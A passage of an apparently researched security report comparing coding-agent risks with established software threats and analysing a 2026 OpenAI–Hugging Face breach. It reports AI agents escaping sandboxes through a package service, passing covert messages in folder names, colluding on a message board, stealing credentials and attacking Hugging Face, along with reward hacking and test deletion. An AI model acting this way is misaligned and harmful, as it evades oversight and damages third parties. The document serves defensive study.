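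A customer who checked only for valid provenance would have caught the first of these. Checking the branch as well would have caught the Red Hat packages. The TanStack packages would have passed both checks, but SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed that attack within minutes.

Automated systems can install a bad release within minutes. npm's staged publishing avoids this by holding each release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, such as a code from a phone. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack but expects few maintainers to turn it on. At the repository agent's company, the delay would give a maintainer time to compare the package with the changes people approved.

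## How do agent risks compare with established software security problems?

Most attacks on coding agents closely resemble attacks that security teams have dealt with for decades. Some of the existing controls work less well for agents because they depend on things an agent doesn't have.

### Five older problems

In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site they are logged in to, for example a transfer request to their bank. The browser attaches their login credentials automatically, so the bank accepts the request as theirs. The cause is ambient authority, as with Hardy's compiler, but web developers found a fix that addresses it directly. The bank puts a secret random value, which the hostile page cannot read, in its own forms and rejects any request without it.

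This fix doesn't work for an agent. The secret value shows that a request came from the bank's own page, but an agent would attach the value to its requests whether they resulted from a maintainer's instruction or an injected one. The agent's tools would need a record of whose text led to each request, which CaMeL's tags provide.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that outsiders can't reach. For example, a website that previews links might fetch an internal page that returns cloud credentials. If a server needs only a few known addresses, its developer can refuse all others. A link previewer has to fetch whatever its users submit, so its owner blocks internal addresses at the network instead, and the same block works for an agent that browses the web. Agents' tools can also contain this flaw and other classic bugs, which have ordinary fixes. Dehghantanha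 says these bugs, including server-side request forgery, appear when tools check their inputs poorly, and cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks.

In an account takeover, an attacker steals a password or login session and poses as its owner. Security teams look for signs such as a new device or an unusual country. A prompt injection produces neither sign, because the real agent makes the requests from its usual machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents authenticate again before every privileged call. That would stop a thief who had copied only a token, but a hijacked agent would pass the check.

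Malware runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. Detection has always been incomplete, and Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every virus. Many companies therefore list the programs that may run and block the rest. Such a list does little to stop prompt injection, because the agent that carries out the attacker's instruction is an approved program.

Cleanup also differs, because malware usually leaves a file or a running process, whereas an injection may leave only a sentence in the agent's memory. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who add instructions to an agent's memory to change its behaviour persistently. If a company wipes the agent's machine and then restores the agent's memory from a backup, it may also restore the attack.

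| Older problem | Shared cause | Fix at the root? | What a defender can observe | Control that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | A program adds its authority to a request that somebody else prompted | Yes for websites, but not for agents | Valid requests from the right account | Separate confirmation of serious actions |
| Server-side request forgery | A trusted machine reaches places an outsider can't | Only where the machine needs few destinations | Connections to unusual addresses | Network rules outside the program |
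| Account takeover | Systems check the credential, not who is directing its use | Partial, since better logins don't protect a stolen session | New devices and locations, but only if somebody steals the credential | Short-lived credentials that are quick to cancel |
| Malware | Outside instructions run with the user's permissions | No | Files and processes, or text in an agent's logs and memory | Isolation and clean backups |
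| Dependency compromise | People install work that they haven't checked | No | New components and changed digests | Pinned versions and approved lists |

Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, attributes much of the difference to a missing boundary between data and instructions. Older software keeps the two apart, for instance by marking areas of memory from which the processor won't run code. In an agent, ordinary language serves as both. But Mostafavi goes too far in treating any untrusted text an agent retrieves as executable code. A processor runs every valid instruction it reaches, while many injections fail against a robust model.

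### STRIDE and the repository agent

STRIDE is a checklist that two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team normally asks how an attacker could cause each of these in each part of a system. If the system includes an agent, the team should also ask how the same harm could happen without an attacker.

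| Threat | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | A hostile tool server offers a tool with the same name as the company's test runner, and the agent calls it | The agent signs a comment with a maintainer's name to get a faster reply |
| Tampering | A contributor edits the rules file so that later sessions skip security tests | The agent deletes a failing test |
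| Repudiation (denying an action) | An employee has the agent delete a branch and denies asking, and the log names only the agent | The agent reports running tests that it skipped |
| Information disclosure | A stranger's issue gets the agent to publish private code | The agent quotes private code in a public comment to explain a bug |
| Denial of service | Somebody opens hundreds of issues on release day, and the build machines can't keep up | The agent reruns a failing build all night |
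| Elevation of privilege | A stranger who can't write to the repository changes a branch through the agent | The agent finds an administrator's key and uses it to finish a task |

The spoofing threat comes from a weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) report that MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to a verified provider. They measured how often this causes an agent connected to several servers to run a tool from the wrong provider.

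A standard STRIDE exercise starts from an attacker, so it doesn't include the right-hand column. STRIDE's categories describe harms, so they also fit an agent that oversteps, provided someone considers that case. But the remedies differ. Restricting who can edit the rules file protects the security tests from a contributor but doesn't stop the agent from deleting a test.

Even with the extra column, the table doesn't cover poor work. The repository agent's patch for issue 212 removed a check on who could read customer records, but the agent was allowed to edit that code, and no data leaked that day. The team would find this problem using STRIDE only if they applied it again to the finished product.

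Listing threats separately in a table can also hide how they connect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hostile text that arrives through a tool, stays in the agent's memory and later causes an unauthorised action. A team using STRIDE might record those as three unrelated entries and fix only the least important one.

### Threat lists written for AI

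OWASP published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the entries and matches most of them with real incidents. MITRE, the non-profit behind the CWE catalogue, also maintains ATLAS, which lists the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability.

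None of the three follows the framings exactly, so these matches are approximate.

| Framing | OWASP entries | Examples in ATLAS | Five countries' classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Goal hijack; tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | Stealing data through an agent's own tools | Privilege |
| Insider | Memory and context poisoning; human-agent trust exploitation; rogue agents | Context poisoning, but no place for an agent's own mistakes | Behaviour; accountability |
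| Pipeline risk | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned training data and altered models | Design and configuration; structural |
| No close match | Unexpected code execution; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures | Moving from one AI system to another | Structural |

The same incident can fit several entries. When a stranger's issue makes the repository agent publish a private file, the incident involves goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the attack on GitHub's MCP server as their example of a supply chain vulnerability, although the agent in that attack was a confused deputy. Categories also overlap in the five countries' guidance, where the procurement agent appears under privilege and the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an unauthorised employee appears under behaviour, although both are confused deputies. Incident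 counts by category are therefore likely to depend heavily on who sorted the incidents.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the clearest gap. The descriptions of all 16 of its broad goals begin "The adversary is", so a team working only from this catalogue would have nowhere to put the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. OWASP's list would cover it under rogue agents, where the example is a 2025 incident at Replit in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats", but defines them as compromised or malicious, which excludes agents that cause damage by mistake.

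The OWASP list and the five classes mostly cover what enters an agent and what it does while running. They say much less about the software it produces, such as the patch without an access check. A team worried about its customers therefore also needs the ordinary pipeline controls or the separate guide to writing code with AI that OWASP announced.

The agencies warn that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. That criticism is fair for the language model list, but less so for OWASP's newer list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading. MITRE has also added techniques specific to agents to ATLAS. In one, which the security company Zenity helped develop, the attacker hides stolen data in the inputs to a tool, such as the text of an email or a customer record, so that the theft looks like normal work.

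An entry in one of these lists doesn't show how often an attack works. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released materials such as code or prompts. Most of those tests involved a single agent and attacks through prompts, memory or tools. Fewer tests covered attacks involving several agents or a person's trust in an agent. Good evidence may exist elsewhere, but a team should probably put more weight on OWASP's entries for goal hijack and tool misuse than on its entry for cascading failures, unless it runs many agents that depend on one another.

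### Treating the agent as untrusted code

Unexpected code execution fits the main alternative to the three analogies, in which the security team treats whatever the agent produces as an untrusted program and confines it. Dehghantanha's description of the model as an untrusted generator of code is an example of this approach.

An advantage of this approach is that the same limits work whether an agent's harmful behavior comes from an injected instruction, a careless mistake or a hidden backdoor. It also uses methods that engineers have tested for decades on untrusted programs.

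Butler Lampson set out the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without it passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the program could save the data in a file, send it in a message, encode it in the bill for its services, or vary its use of the computer in a pattern the owner could observe. A program that could contact nothing else would be safe, but he considered total isolation impractical. He added that any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too.

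Later engineers settled for partial confinement. In 1996, Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and colleagues at Berkeley built Janus to confine the programs that browsers used to display downloaded documents. A hostile document could take over a viewer through a bug, so Janus checked the viewer's requests to the operating system and refused any that the viewer didn't need. Modern browsers similarly confine the code that processes web pages. The repository agent is in a similar situation, since it has to read material from strangers to be useful and may come under their control.

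Coding-agent sandboxes, such as those around Codex and GitHub's agentic workflows, mainly restrict access to files and the network. When the operating system enforces these limits, they also cover programs the agent starts, as Lampson's rule requires. For example, a malicious package the agent installs in the sandbox can't read the developer's other files.

An agent fully isolated in a sandbox can't do much. The repository agent has to fetch issues, download packages and deliver a patch. Its model usually runs on the supplier's computers, so even looking for a bug in private code means sending some of that code to the supplier. A person or program still has to judge the actions that reach outside the sandbox, and it is sensible to consider whose authority an action uses, or what customers will install because of it.

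An agent can also do harm through an output that the company has approved. The agent in Levi's GitLost attack leaked private text in a public comment, an approved output like Lampson's bill. Lampson proposed letting the customer control what went into the bill. For the repository agent, that would mean having a maintainer read each comment before it became public.

Patches are harder to confine. Even if the agent's sandbox is perfect, once a maintainer accepts a patch, the build system and then customers' computers run it outside the sandbox. Cline's sorting agent could not publish anything, but its job shared a cache with a job that could. By Lampson's rule, any machine that runs the agent's output before review must also be confined. Customers' computers can't be confined this way, because customers install the product to use it.

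Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Treating an agent as untrusted code is still a good starting point for any agent that runs commands. This approach is weakest when the agent's job is to change something valuable, because the company then has to let the change out of the sandbox.

### How much of this is new?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for using existing cyber security frameworks because they see AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. Principles such as layered defences, identity management and incident response therefore still apply. However, their document also warns about governance designed for people and describes risks that go beyond those of traditional software.

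These positions are compatible. The team that already handles security incidents should handle those involving agents, since it has the logs, the contacts and the authority to switch things off. But it may need to work differently. Reviewing an employee's access once a year can be reasonable, whereas the agencies recommend that systems check an agent's authorisation on every request.

Others make stronger claims. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions, though they were launching their own project's product at the time. Anbiaee and colleagues consider the traditional focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability insufficient for agents, yet they sort their threats by a scheme they describe as consistent with those three properties and with STRIDE. This suggests that the old categories still describe the harm well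 and that the difficulty is in preventing it.

One way to separate new kinds of risk from familiar risks made worse by speed and scale is to imagine an agent that works no faster than a clerk. Many problems would be much more manageable. Somebody might have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had taken an hour instead of nine seconds. Analysts could read the logs, and a company with thirty agents instead of Anthropic's 30,000 could know what each one was doing. Overly broad tokens, forgotten keys and poisoned packages would still be dangerous, as they were before agents existed. For all of these problems, companies mainly need to apply familiar controls more strictly and automate more of them.

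An agent's failure to separate instructions from data would remain even if it ran more slowly. This problem differs in kind from established software security problems, but it is familiar to organisations, whose staff have always received convincing letters from fraudsters. Like an employee, an agent can be persuaded, but it also has a program's direct access to systems.

Agents also look for another route when something blocks them. An ordinary program that lacks a permission usually stops with an error, and an engineer can read its code to see what else it might try. The PocketOS agent searched for a different credential, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the model's weights. A restriction that blocks only the obvious route is therefore much weaker against an agent than against an ordinary program.

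Repairs to an agent are also harder to test. When engineers fix an ordinary bug, they can usually rerun the input that caused it and check that the failure is gone. An agent may respond differently to the same prompt, so one good run is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the repository agent still deletes failing tests in 1% of runs after the company rewrites its instructions. If the runs are independent, the chance of no deletions in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The company would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, and it would have to start again whenever the supplier updated the model.

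## What does the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach show about the three framings?

In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its AI agents had taken over, then resumed the kind of testing that had led to the takeover. Within about a day, agents found a new way onto the internet. By 13 July they had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The public record is detailed enough to apply each framing to the same facts.

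### One package service, one credential

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products to find out the most the models could do.

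The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own instance of Artifactory, a commercial package service that fetched packages from the public internet and kept copies. Agents without internet access could therefore send requests to a program that had it. Many research jobs also shared one Artifactory credential, so agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart could leave files where others would find them.

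| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, one left a note in the package service asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own | No reported alert |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service | An alert on 27 June led responders to the run and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
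| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocked the service out | An alert on 5 July revealed an administrator-level compromise. Staff rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new jobs |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 10 July | One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board | No reported alert |
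| 11–13 July | Agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems | No reported alert. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The repair in early July closed the route to administrator rights that responders had found. But agents could still create folders in the rebuilt service without logging in, and they began using the folder names as messages.

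At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content they found the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to hacking tests.

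### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating on tests, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

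Accounts of the agents' aim have changed. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had gone to Hugging Face to get test solutions. Two researchers from the AI evaluation non-profit METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then examined the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data. But the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

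Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, often after noting that it was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined. A small minority of agents refused to take part. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

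Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had a similar view of the motive, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence has limits, though. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they used AI models for much of the reading, even though they say these models are often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its actions.

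### Insiders at OpenAI, outsiders at Hugging Face

From OpenAI's side, the agents were insiders. They had valid access to the package service, and the first message board required only the credential OpenAI had given them, with no security flaw. They then went far beyond their tasks.

The insider framing also explains the detection failures well. OpenAI treated connected warnings as isolated events, as the organisation in the CERT guide's logic-bomb case did. One team saw the messages in May and responders found the message board again in June, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company had several chances to act earlier.

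Letting the June run continue was an understandable mistake. The alert was about an agent scanning OpenAI's research network, and agents in hacking tests normally scan, so a baseline of past activity would have helped little. Comparing the action with the task would have been more useful, because an ExploitGym task concerns one target program and gives an agent no reason to scan the company's network. The shared credential also made it harder to tell which agent had done what.

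OpenAI was slow to stop the agents even when responders took an alert seriously. The first alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores. That day, agents running on a different model also regained administrator rights over the package service, using key material that earlier agents had left there, which shows that cutting off one agent does little good if the next can use what it left behind.

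The insider framing fits Hugging Face's side poorly. Hugging Face had given these agents no access, so to its security team they were outside attackers with leaked passwords. The number of agents is also a problem for the framing. Separation of duties works among people because most colleagues would refuse to help with a crime, and some would report it. Here, hundreds of agents cooperated within hours. A few tried to obstruct the attack, for instance by stopping a transfer of private data, but OpenAI mentions none that alerted a member of staff.

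### A package service that worked in both directions

A team concerned with pipeline risk would have examined the package service closely, because so many research jobs depended on it. But it would probably have looked for malicious packages, the usual worry with such a service, rather than a route to the internet. OpenAI had installed the service partly to keep agents off the internet, and the agents used it to get out. Signatures and provenance records would not have helped, because they don't restrict what else such a service can do.

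The agents also tried something closer to an ordinary supply-chain attack. From 9 July, one of them replaced a trusted image (a packaged copy of a program and its environment) in the service's cache with an altered version, so that its test target would load that version and make the task easy. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. Pinning the image should have stopped any job from loading it.

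On 13 July, agents reached Hugging Face's own pipeline. They changed a private source repository and opened a draft pull request, which started an automated build job. The change never reached a release. If it had, it could have harmed people with no connection to either company's systems, and the pipeline framing would have been the most important of the three. As it is, the pipeline framing explains how the agents got out of the sandbox, but not why they tried to or why nobody stopped them.

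### Which programs were the deputies?

The package service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The agents had no permission to contact outside addresses, but the service did, and it used its own access to carry out their requests. Hugging Face's dataset processor was another. It opened files that agents had uploaded through ordinary users' accounts, and it returned information from production systems that those users had no right to see.

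This description leads to specific fixes. A package service needs to contact only a few public registries, so a firewall outside it can block all its other connections. A program that opens strangers' datasets should run where it cannot reach production credentials. Both fixes would also help against a human attacker.

The confused deputy framing explains much less about the agents themselves. No outside attacker had written instructions for them to find. OpenAI had asked them to pass a test, and they chose how to do it. The nearest thing to a prompt injection was the "GO" message, since an agent followed text from a source it had no reason to obey. But the agent that posted the message had much the same access as the agent that read it, so the first gained little authority, and the privilege-drop rule would have removed almost none of the second's privileges.

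### What the untrusted-code view would have recommended

An engineer who thought of each agent as a hostile program could easily have justified that view. The test rewarded breaking into software, and OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual restraint, so it was safest to assume that the agents would attack anything within reach, including the package service.

By Lampson's rule, that service needed confining too. OpenAI could have given each run its own copy, loaded with a fixed set of packages and cut off from the internet, and deleted it when the run ended. This would have removed both the message board and the way out. It would also have been a considerable burden, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and some tasks may have needed packages that nobody had thought to include.

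An event on 9 July supports this view. An agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls, which treated the agent as hostile, blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service, a trusted service that was exempt from those controls.

Confinement also has limits. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blames its models' alignment (how well their goals match their developers' intentions) as much as its security. These agents found several previously unknown flaws, and a better sandbox might still have others.

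### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan draws on all three framings and on the untrusted-code view.

| Change | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Remove the package service from research sandboxes, and isolate, restrict or replace other shared services | Pipeline risk and confused deputy |
| Bar high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, directly or through another system | Untrusted code |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control | Untrusted code |
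| Use OpenAI's own models to test the barriers regularly | Untrusted code |
| Monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation | Insider |
| Pause the activity if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Insider |
| Define who must respond to misbehaviour, and who can stop or restart a run | Insider |
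| Train models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible | Insider |
| Train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources | Confused deputy |

The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable of these. On 27 June, the investigators had correctly identified the run and its message board, but they had no rule that made stopping the default. The new rule would have required them to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

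Despite the ban on internet access, high-risk jobs can still use a service that stores copies of web pages when a task needs it. In May, agents misused a service of this kind to write to Hugging Face with other people's credentials. OpenAI says it now applies tighter controls, but this is again a shared service with more access than the agents that use it.

### Tests after the fact

OpenAI also tested whether the safeguards in its products would have helped. It ran its automated reviewer, Auto-review, on records of the incident and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In a separate experiment, giving agents the instructions and scaffolding used in a production system could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day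 before the breach.

These results all come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company describes the Auto-review and 100-fold results as preliminary. None of these safeguards was running during the original tests. The technical report attributes the 100-fold figure to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to Codex's in another. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour, so they were likely to do well on the same records.

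Even if the figures are right, the practical benefit is smaller than it looks from them. A flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had an accurate alert two weeks before the breach. A 100-fold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, would still leave seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials that the others went on to use. Seven agents would probably have done less damage than 700, but the harm doesn't fall in proportion to the number of agents when they share a message board.

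### Criticism and the California lawsuit

Outside critics have focused more on OpenAI's oversight than on the flaws its agents found. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and IANS's experts think OpenAI left open what standards the industry should adopt. No independent party has publicly checked OpenAI's remedies. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

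On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking consumer protection law, and it wants a court order and financial penalties. In its complaint, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

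The claim that the attack was foreseeable is strong for the period after 5 July. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over the package service, and it restarted testing two days later. The claim is weaker for the choice of victim, because although agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's incidents partly support that reply, but the reply doesn't address the criticism of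 how OpenAI handled its own alerts. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after the repairs, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. That is four times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, although the rule covers only the most severe alerts and OpenAI may not have rated this one that severe.
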